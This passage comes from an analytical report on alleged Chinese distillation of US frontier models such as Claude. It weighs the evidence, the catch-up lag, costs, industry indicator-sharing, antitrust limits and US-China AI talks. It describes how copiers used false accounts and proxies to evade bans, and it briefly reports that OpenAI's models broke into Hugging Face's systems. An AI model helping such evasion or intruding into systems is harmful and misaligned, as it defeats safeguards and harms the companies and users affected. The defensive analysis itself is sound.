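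A model calling itself Claude may be only weak evidence that it was distilled from Claude, since models can also learn the name from web text. To use invented numbers, if 30% of models distilled from Claude used the name in some test, and 20% of models that had only been trained on web text mentioning Claude did too, seeing a model use it would raise a 50% estimate of distillation to only 60%. The name also does not distinguish Fable from Opus. A model that doesn't use the name could still have been distilled from Claude, because a copier can easily replace "Claude" with "Kimi" in the training data.

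Similarity tests could provide better evidence. Researchers can measure the probability K3 assigns to passages written by Fable, by Opus and by unrelated models, then repeat the measurement on a Kimi model from before Fable's release. If the probability increased much more for Fable's passages than for the others between the earlier model and K3, that would suggest that K3 was trained on Fable's text. Researchers can't compare K3's weights with Claude's, as HonestAGI compared Huawei's with Alibaba's, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private.

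Even then, Fable and Opus may write too similarly for the test to distinguish them, and K3's training data might have included Fable's text from public web pages. Neither Kratsios nor the agencies cited such a test when they accused Moonshot.

### How much Fable could have contributed

Moonshot probably trained on Claude's output, given the pipeline Anthropic described, though outsiders still have only Anthropic's account of what its logs contain. Some of that output could have come from Fable, most plausibly from the three days in June, but no public evidence shows that any did, or that the Fable output was "significant". The dates and the engineering are evidence against the stronger claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable. Anthropic could do most to settle the question by publishing the number of Fable exchanges it traced to Moonshot before 16 July.

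## How much of the catch-up does copying explain?

Moonshot and its rivals could have trained on a lot of copied text without gaining much from it. Judging how much copying helped requires knowing how long rivals take to match a capability after it first appears in a leading model (the catch-up lag), and how much longer they would have taken without distillation. Several groups measure the lag. Nobody outside the companies can observe what would have happened without copying, so the evidence for that part comes from experiments with smaller models, costs, and comparisons between companies.

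### How long is the lag?

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as matching the best model if it scores higher in just 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results. When Epoch required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the gap rose to six months.

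The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The same data can therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months. For Chinese models, open or closed, Epoch AI gives an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), runs its own tests. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with capability θᵢ solves a task of difficulty δⱼ with probability

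pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI finds the values of model ability (θ) and task difficulty (δ) that best fit all the results, then puts θ on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

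Two months later, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute also saw the gap narrow in tests of hacking skill. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Kimi K3 was three to five months behind. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought the lag was at least four months and more likely six.

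| Period | Follower | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Most of 2025 | Open-weight models, hacking skill | 6–10 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| First half of 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking skill | 4–7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
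| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3–5 months | Interconnects |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | thezvi |

The lag shrank, grew and then shrank again. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, plotted Epoch's index in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an online companion to an October 2026 report. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points. At 14 points a year, gaps of 3, 9 and 5 points equal lags of roughly two and a half months, eight months and four months.

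Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones in late 2026 differ. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index with harder tasks and more private tests. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that the best Chinese model on the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the old version, so the change of tests probably caused much of its fall. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a different index, on which K3.1 Pro matched an American closed model within 93 days. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

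### Why benchmark scores can understate the gap

V4 Pro was about two months behind the leaders on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, rather than eight months. CAISI found the larger gap using tests that developers could not practise on. V4 Pro scored 90% on the public GPQA Diamond test, against 91% for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern against Opus 4.8, scoring 98.6% to 97.1% on a public mathematics test but 42% to 61% on PortBench.

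A developer can raise its model's scores on public tests by training on similar problems, with or without a teacher model. Distillation may raise them further if the copier builds its prompts from those tests, but researchers can't use private tests to separate the effect of distillation from that of training on similar problems.

Percentage gaps are even less informative. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), while *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. When models approach full marks, these gaps shrink even if one model remains much more reliable. A model that scores 97% is only two points behind one that scores 99% but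 makes three times as many mistakes.

Scores reach this ceiling sooner on old tests, so Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks for every period. Leading developers also keep some of their best models private, so comparisons of released models understate their lead.

The gap also depends on the skill. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 12 wins for K3 over Fable on the 35 tests that Moonshot published. K3 was much weaker at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of the program, whereas the strongest models did in 20 cases on average. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so members of the public would see a smaller difference.

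### What a student can learn from a teacher

Early research suggested that developers gained little by copying a model's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned its confident style without its knowledge. Using a better base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

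Even then, copying a narrow skill worked better. Training the largest student model on 6,000 factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT raised its accuracy on a similar test from 20% to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

s1 could gain so much from only 1,000 examples because, by 2025, base models contained much more knowledge and teacher models produced reasoning traces. Larger collections can still help. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions, teachers and answers. The final 7-billion-weight student, trained on 1.2 million examples, solved 53% of the 2025 AIME problems, about 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

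Agent skills also transfer. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues recorded stronger models fixing software and kept 491 successful attempts. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on these raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real programming problems, from 7% to 21%. In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues trained a model of the same size on about 5,000 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored 40%, compared with the 62% Anthropic had reported for Claude.

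If each of those 5,000 attempts took 40 exchanges, the whole collection needed about 200,000 exchanges, one-eightieth of the 16 million that Anthropic reported in February. This fits Anthropic's claim in its September report that its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had taken. If that claim is right, blocking half of a company's requests might reduce the benefit by much less than half.

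Anthropic also found that distillation can improve skills the copier did not target. A distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects. This contradicts the 2023 result. Reasoning traces could explain the difference, since they can teach habits that are useful in any subject, such as checking one's work. Anthropic published no scores, model sizes or numbers of exchanges for either finding, so other researchers can't tell how large the gains were.

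Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how the benefit of distillation changes with scale. They pretrained students on teachers' full probabilities, using models of up to 12.6 billion weights. A student's final performance depended on its size, the amount of text it trained on and the quality of its teacher. Distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of student training, which rose with the student's size. For a developer who had to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training was the better use of computing power.

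A company that copies a rival's model is in the favourable position, because someone else has paid for the teacher. But it usually gets only the teacher's text, and it starts with a much stronger student than these experiments used. A Qwen model that could barely work as an agent had far more to learn from Claude than the models of a developer such as Moonshot, which could already reason and use tools. The gains above are therefore probably larger than a near-frontier developer would get from the same data.

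### What the copied text costs

Anthropic's February total was 16 million exchanges. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, the copiers collected 32 billion tokens, which would cost $480,000 at $15 per million. The 2,000-token average is a guess, and prices vary. Fortune (2026) gives a price of $50 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.

| Exchanges | Tokens per answer | Price per million | Total tokens | Cost |
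|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 500 | $15 | 8 billion | $120,000 |
| 16 million | 2,000 | $15 | 32 billion | $480,000 |
| 16 million | 2,000 | $50 | 32 billion | $1.6 million |
| 16 million | 20,000 | $50 | 320 billion | $16 million |
| 151 million (Alibaba, summer 2026) | 2,000 | $15 | 302 billion | $4.5 million |

These sums exclude the cost of filtering the answers and of the text that the copier sends, which can be long in agent sessions. They also don't account for resellers' discounts.

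The 32 billion tokens are about 0.6% of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3, too few to replace pretraining. But they are a lot for fine-tuning, since DeepSeek used only about 4.3 billion to fine-tune R1. The copied text also cost far less than training a frontier model. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 20 times as much computing power as DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run cost $5.6 million. At the same price per calculation, training GPT-5 would have cost about $110 million, more than 200 times the price of the copied text.

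The copier still has to train its own model, so that ratio does not mean that it saves $110 million. A better comparison is with other ways of getting the same data. Lambert estimated that a human judgement between two answers costs $1 to $10 or more, so 16 million of them would cost at least $16 million. Having experts write the answers would cost far more.

A copier could instead use an open-weight model as the teacher. At the $4.40 per million tokens that Fortune gives for GLM-5.2, 32 billion tokens cost about $140,000. American companies do this too. Thinking Machines, for example, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Unauthorised access to Claude is therefore worth only as much as Claude's advantage over the best open-weight teacher, which may be large for agent work and small for mathematics. But if some of GLM-5.2's ability comes from Claude, as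 Anthropic's account of Zhipu's training methods suggests, a company that trains a model on GLM-5.2's outputs is indirectly copying Claude.

### Do the heaviest copiers have the best models?

Judging by Anthropic's summer figures, converted to daily averages, the companies that copied most did not tend to have the best models. They should have if copying were the main cause of a company's success.

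| Company | Claude exchanges a day | Standing of its models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1.6 million | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.2 on Epoch's index in April |
| DeepSeek | 860,000 | V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the US frontier in April |
| Moonshot | 250,000 | Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, and K3 led open models in July |
| Zhipu | 200,000 | GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April, and GLM-5.2 probably led open models in June |

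The two companies with the least traffic alternated at the top of the open-weight rankings. Moonshot still had the best Chinese model in December, although Alibaba had sent more than six times as many requests over the summer. In its February figures, Anthropic attributed 23 times as many exchanges to Moonshot as to DeepSeek, but Epoch's scores for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 differ by less than two points, well within the margin of error.

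Four companies are too few for a reliable correlation, and the counts omit text copied from OpenAI and Google. Weaker companies may also copy more because they are behind. Anthropic claims that Claude's transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, but Alibaba released the first models in both series before 22 April, when Anthropic's earliest count for the company begins. The exchanges used to train those models must have come earlier, and Anthropic has not published their number. Even so, the comparison makes it unlikely that the amount of copying determines which Chinese company leads.

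### The other causes

The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. This gap helps explain why Chinese developers are behind, but makes it harder to explain how they stay so close. Epoch's estimates show how much Chinese developers achieved with small training runs, though its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

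| Model | Released | Training calculations (10²⁴) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

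DeepSeek gained 13 points in a year while using only about a quarter more computing power. Nine of those points came between V3 and the updated R1. Reinforcement learning was probably the main reason, and DeepSeek had published a working method for it. Some developers suspected DeepSeek of copying from Gemini, which may also have contributed. But training had become more efficient for everyone, and OpenAI, which did not need to copy a rival, reached a similar score with gpt-oss-120b using a similar amount of computing power.

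Followers can also skip a leader's failed experiments without copying any outputs. *Just Security* cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may "partly explain" how Chinese companies approach the frontier with less computing power. Cheaper training and published methods could explain the rest, though nobody has measured how much each factor contributes.

Open weights spread improvements among Chinese companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, argues that this openness lets these companies innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen.

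Talent is harder to measure. In November 2025, CAISI saw "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies reaching the domestic frontier. This could be because skilled engineers are spread across many companies, or because the companies buy answers from the same American models through the same resellers. K3's new architecture is better evidence of talent.

### Is distillation the core or a supplement?

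The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "core" of Chinese AI development. The companies' behaviour supports this view. Alibaba and others went to great trouble to hide their requests and resumed after Anthropic banned their accounts, so they presumably thought the answers were valuable. Thezvi judged K3's post-training to be closer to the frontier than its pretraining, as one would expect if Moonshot had copied the kind of text that developers use in post-training.

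SCSP adds that a student model keeps what it has learned even if an American developer closes the account, and that others can build on the model if its developer releases the weights. SCSP also recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains and warns that "Convergence does not establish causation." It concedes that benchmark scores alone can't separate a company's own progress from the gains of distillation.

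The companies' persistence is weaker evidence of a large benefit than it seems, because the answers are so cheap. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would pay $480,000 for answers that improved it even slightly. The risk of sanctions is a further deterrent, but it was low before 2026.

Lambert and other researchers call distillation a supplement, and the timing is consistent with their view. The gap was smallest in January 2025, before most of the campaigns Anthropic has counted, and DeepSeek had narrowed it largely through its own reinforcement learning. Lambert credits K3 to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms, architecture and training environments. Moonshot would have needed to do most of that work with or without Claude.

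K3's weakness at hacking has become evidence both for and against copying. The Decoder argued that the weakness fits the distillation allegations. A model would learn little about hacking from a teacher model that refuses to help with it, and Fable has strong safeguards against hacking. But Anthropic's own research found that hacking skill can improve even when the copied text contains little about it. K3 might also be weak at hacking because Moonshot focused on coding and office work, which customers pay for.

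The change in the lag gives a rough idea of how much copying could have contributed. On the conversion above, the lag fell from about eight months in November 2025 to about four in July 2026, while Chinese companies were distilling American models on a large scale. If copying caused the entire drop, it saved about four months. Reinforcement learning, new designs and larger models must have contributed too, which would lower that figure. But without copying, the lag might have grown as American models improved, which would raise it. Distillation probably shortened the lag by weeks or a few months, and it was not the main reason Chinese companies could build near-frontier models.

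### Can a copier overtake its teacher?

A student that only imitates its teacher will usually remain worse, but a copier can do more than imitate. If a program can check the answers, the copier can ask several times and keep only the correct ones. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem 40% of the time. In eight independent attempts, it will find at least one solution with probability

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁸ ≈ 98%

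A student model trained only on a teacher's correct solutions may learn to solve similar problems on its first attempt more often than the teacher does. It could also learn coding from one teacher and writing from another, and so outperform each of them at something. Busbridge and colleagues found that students sometimes outperformed weaker teachers even when the training data wasn't filtered for correct solutions.

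Copying does not provide solutions to problems that every available teacher model fails, so a developer needs its own reinforcement learning to solve them. A company that overtakes the leader will do so mainly through that training, even if copying first brought it close. Every model that set a new high on Epoch's index through the end of 2025 was American.

Timing also limits copying, because a company can't distil a model before its developer lets customers use it. If the developer tests a new model privately for two months, and the copier then needs five weeks to collect answers, train and test, the copier will be more than three months behind on anything it learns only from that model.

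## Did copying lead developers or governments to cooperate?

Apart from delaying a release, a developer can slow copiers by finding their accounts sooner, and competitors can help it find them. When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, it said it was sharing the digital traces copiers leave with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on unauthorised distillation the same day. Six weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun exchanging information through the Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023.

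This is defensive cooperation, not the cooperation between rivals that the mutual-vulnerability argument predicts.

### What the developers share

The Forum did not have to build a new system for distillation. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The members taking part are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share three kinds of information:

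- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon

Distillation through false accounts fits the second category. The Forum's February brief also presented it as a safety problem, because a copy may have the original model's dangerous abilities but not its safeguards. Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as profiling a group of attackers, so a company may not use a competitor's warning to improve its own products.

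Proxy services reach Claude through cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own API, so it helps that the members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest of those platforms. But Elon Musk's xAI was not a member in May 2026, although American agencies later listed its Grok models among those that Chinese companies had distilled.

The US government encouraged this kind of cooperation. In a memo of 23 April, quoted by Just Security, the White House promised to tell American developers which foreign actors were distilling their models and how, and to help the companies "better coordinate" against them. A bill in the House would set up a confidential channel for developers to report to the government. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI urged developers to compare the activity they saw with what was seen by cloud platforms and API aggregators, which sell access to many companies'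 models through one interface. The agencies also wanted allied countries to take part.

### How shared indicators expose a campaign

Copiers spread their requests over several companies so that none of them sees a suspicious total. The Forum has not published its procedure for catching them. The following invented example, a campaign with 200 accounts at each of three developers, illustrates how sharing could work:

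1. Developer A notices 20 accounts that send almost identical prompts and share a few payment cards. It bans them and records the cards, the network addresses and the wording of the prompts.
2. A removes other customers' private data and sends these indicators to developers B and C. It scrambles the card numbers in a way that lets the others check for a match without learning the numbers.
3. B searches its records and finds 50 accounts that used the same cards. Each looked ordinary by itself, but together they reveal more network addresses and a second set of prompts.
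4. B sends the new indicators back. A searches again and finds 90 accounts it had missed.
5. A cloud company checks who rented the machines at those addresses, which may identify the customer behind the accounts.

Combining indicators also protects innocent customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and an indicator appears on half of copiers' accounts and 1% of other accounts. An account with that indicator has a 5% chance of being a copier's, so a developer that banned every match would ban about 20 innocent customers for each copier. If an account also matches a second, independent indicator that is just as informative, the chance rises to 71%. A third such indicator raises it above 99%.

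Real indicators are less independent than this. Unrelated customers of the same proxy service may share its cards and addresses, so several matches may show only that they used the same reseller. Speed also matters, because the agencies found that copiers' software automatically switches to another route when a developer blocks one. Sharing account data does little against a company that buys stored conversations from other customers, because that company may have no account of its own.

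### Has sharing worked?

The clearest sign of success came before Bloomberg's report, in February, when Anthropic used other companies' observations of the same customers to support some of its attributions. The Frontier Model Forum has since reported "concrete safety and security improvements" from its whole programme. Its *Progress Update* mentions vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols among the material members exchanged, but gives no count of copiers' accounts found this way.

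Sharing information did not stop the copying, given the traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in the summer of 2026. Some of that traffic might have gone unnoticed without other companies' help, in which case the high count would partly reflect better detection. No developer has published how many accounts it banned because of another's warning, or how long copiers' accounts lasted before a ban. Those figures would help to distinguish more copying from better detection.

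In September, the agencies advised American companies to "establish" sharing across organisations, five months after three of those companies had reportedly begun doing so. This suggests that the existing arrangements were still too narrow.

### Competition law as an obstacle

The companies at first shared little about distillation, partly because they were unsure what competition law allowed, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Just Security. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

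Just Security's contributor expects such sharing to pass the rule of reason, because telling a competitor about a fraudulent payment card doesn't raise prices or keep a product off the market. But that test requires a judgement about each case, and cautious company lawyers may delay information that is useful for only a few days. An agreement to refuse the same customers would be riskier, since competitors would be deciding together whom to serve. Companies can reduce that risk by sharing the evidence and then deciding separately whether to ban an account.

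Cybersecurity companies faced the same uncertainty a decade earlier. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that competition law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Congress made this a legal exemption in 2015. A contributor to Just Security recommends the same two steps for distillation, first official guidance and then a law.

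In December 2024, however, the two agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department later acknowledged that this left industry without guidance and asked for public comments on what new guidelines should cover.

### Did cooperation spread to safety?

OpenAI and Anthropic worked together on safety before they were known to be sharing information about copiers. In 2025, each company ran safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Felstead suggests they may have left out unreleased models because of concerns about competition law.

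In 2026, AI companies and their employees began to discuss slowing down together. In June, an Anthropic Institute essay about AI systems that could design their own successors raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

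Some signatories gave their reasons in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Both worried about the speed of AI development, which would be dangerous even without copying.

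The companies' leaders took up the idea by September. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

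On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs relied on the executives' public statements and did not dispute that the safety concerns were genuine. They argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

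Competition law is a greater obstacle to a pause than to sharing information about copiers. A pause limits companies' output, which is a standard example of what the Sherman Act forbids. A 1984 law on joint research reduces the legal risk for many collaborations, but Felstead notes that it excludes agreements to restrict output.

Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation antitrust law allows. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives the companies several ways to work together on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

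The Trump administration also treated the two kinds of cooperation differently. It had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but when AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together, it dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shield themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had opposed withdrawing the guidelines in 2024, but he too doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

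Working together against copiers may still have made safety cooperation easier. The same three companies took part in both, and their lawyers had to answer similar questions. The International Center for Law & Economics treats both as examples of legal uncertainty discouraging useful cooperation. But none of the companies has publicly said that its work on distillation led to the talks about pace.

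The extent to which Chinese developers rely on copying also affects how much of their lead American companies would lose in a slowdown. If Chinese developers depended mainly on distillation, an American pause would slow them too, because they would have nothing new to copy. Since their own research probably contributes more than distillation, they could keep catching up during the pause. American companies therefore have a reason to want China included in any agreement.

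### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments discussed AI in the same months in which they were arguing about copying.

| Date in 2026 | Dispute over copying | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House issues its memo on distillation, and the State Department reportedly sends Beijing a formal message | – |
| May | – | A summit in Beijing agrees on new AI safety talks |
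| July | The White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable | – |
| 8–18 September | American agencies name six Chinese companies, and China threatens countermeasures | – |
| Late September | – | The governments hold their first talks of the new round, then agree on a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| November | – | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |

The September talks were part of wider trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed that each government notify the other about AI incidents that affect national security. For example, if an AI agent in one country attacked computers in the other, a warning could stop officials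 from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack.

Later that week, Trump and Xi met in Washington. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold another round in November, and set up a communication channel. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* describes the channel as one for emergencies.

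None of these terms restricts distillation or AI development. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi said AI must always remain under human control.

In October, the United States and China were discussing whether to make AI cooperation a formal result of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that after the meeting Trump spoke of an agreement that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account repeated Xi's September statement about human control. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that Bessent had announced an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written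 statement included it.

### Agenda item, motive or irritant?

Copying caused friction between the United States and China but did not stop their talks. The April memo came while Trump was preparing for the Beijing summit, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's warning of countermeasures, reported by Martindale, came less than a week before Xi arrived in Washington.

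It is less clear whether officials discussed copying at the AI talks. The United States had reportedly raised it with Beijing directly through the State Department's message, but as a complaint rather than a subject for joint rules. The negotiators could have raised it again in September alongside trade, especially since Xi's main requests included looser chip controls. The term "joint guardrails" is also vague enough to include limits on distillation. But the two governments' public commitments cover risks, incidents and human control.

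Those commitments have other likely causes. Brookings' *From Geneva*, a podcast recorded in the summer, describes a shared worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. That summer, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave both governments a recent example of an incident a channel might cover. The former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Such information is more valuable when China is only months behind, so fast catch-up may have strengthened the case for talks even if copying did not.

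American developers also wanted China to be part of an agreement. On 23 September, 13 days after Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distillation, Amodei asked the UN Security Council for rules that all countries could accept. He suggested starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways for governments to check whether others were keeping their promises and a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. They said they wanted this because AI had become a threat to global security. American and Chinese developers have not announced any talks with each other about distillation.

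### Which cooperation did copying cause?

Every form of cooperation described here followed R1, so the useful evidence is the reasons people gave and the arrangements that already existed.

| Cooperation | Stated reason | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| The Forum's sharing agreement, March 2025 | Risks to public safety and security | A mandate to share information, from the Forum's founding |
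| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests, 2025 | Safety | Each company's own safety tests |
| Sharing about distillation, 2026 | Copying | The Forum's sharing agreement |
| Work on slowing AI development, 2026 | Danger from rapid progress | OpenAI's promise in its charter to help a safer rival in some cases |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | AI's risks, benefits and incidents | Earlier government talks in Geneva |
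| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | Guardrails and human control | The September dialogue |

Sharing information about distillation is the only cooperation that clearly resulted from copying, though the companies already had a system for exchanging information and copying gave them a new use for it. The March 2025 agreement came only two months after R1, but its stated purpose was much broader than protecting models from copiers.

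The diplomatic talks also have a longer history. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, eight months before R1. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statements in Shenzhen about human control therefore largely continued earlier diplomacy.

### Could hostility still lead to an agreement?

An optimist could reply that governments often negotiate only after a dispute has become damaging. In 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and by the summer of 2015 Barack Obama's administration was preparing sanctions. That September, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They also agreed to hold regular talks and set up a hotline. American officials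 later accused China of breaking the agreement.

A Just Security article describes a similar route for distillation. If the president has discretion over sanctions, American officials can offer to withhold them in exchange for Chinese developers stopping their campaigns, giving up their false accounts and making verifiable commitments. China would not necessarily have to admit to any copying, just as it did not admit to commercial hacking in 2015.

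Such a deal would show that threatening penalties can produce an agreement. It would not necessarily support the mutual-vulnerability argument, because the Chinese side would be agreeing in order to keep its access to American technology and markets rather than to protect its own models from theft. The deal would also be hard to enforce, because a fall in traffic could mean either that the copying had stopped or that the copiers were hiding it better.

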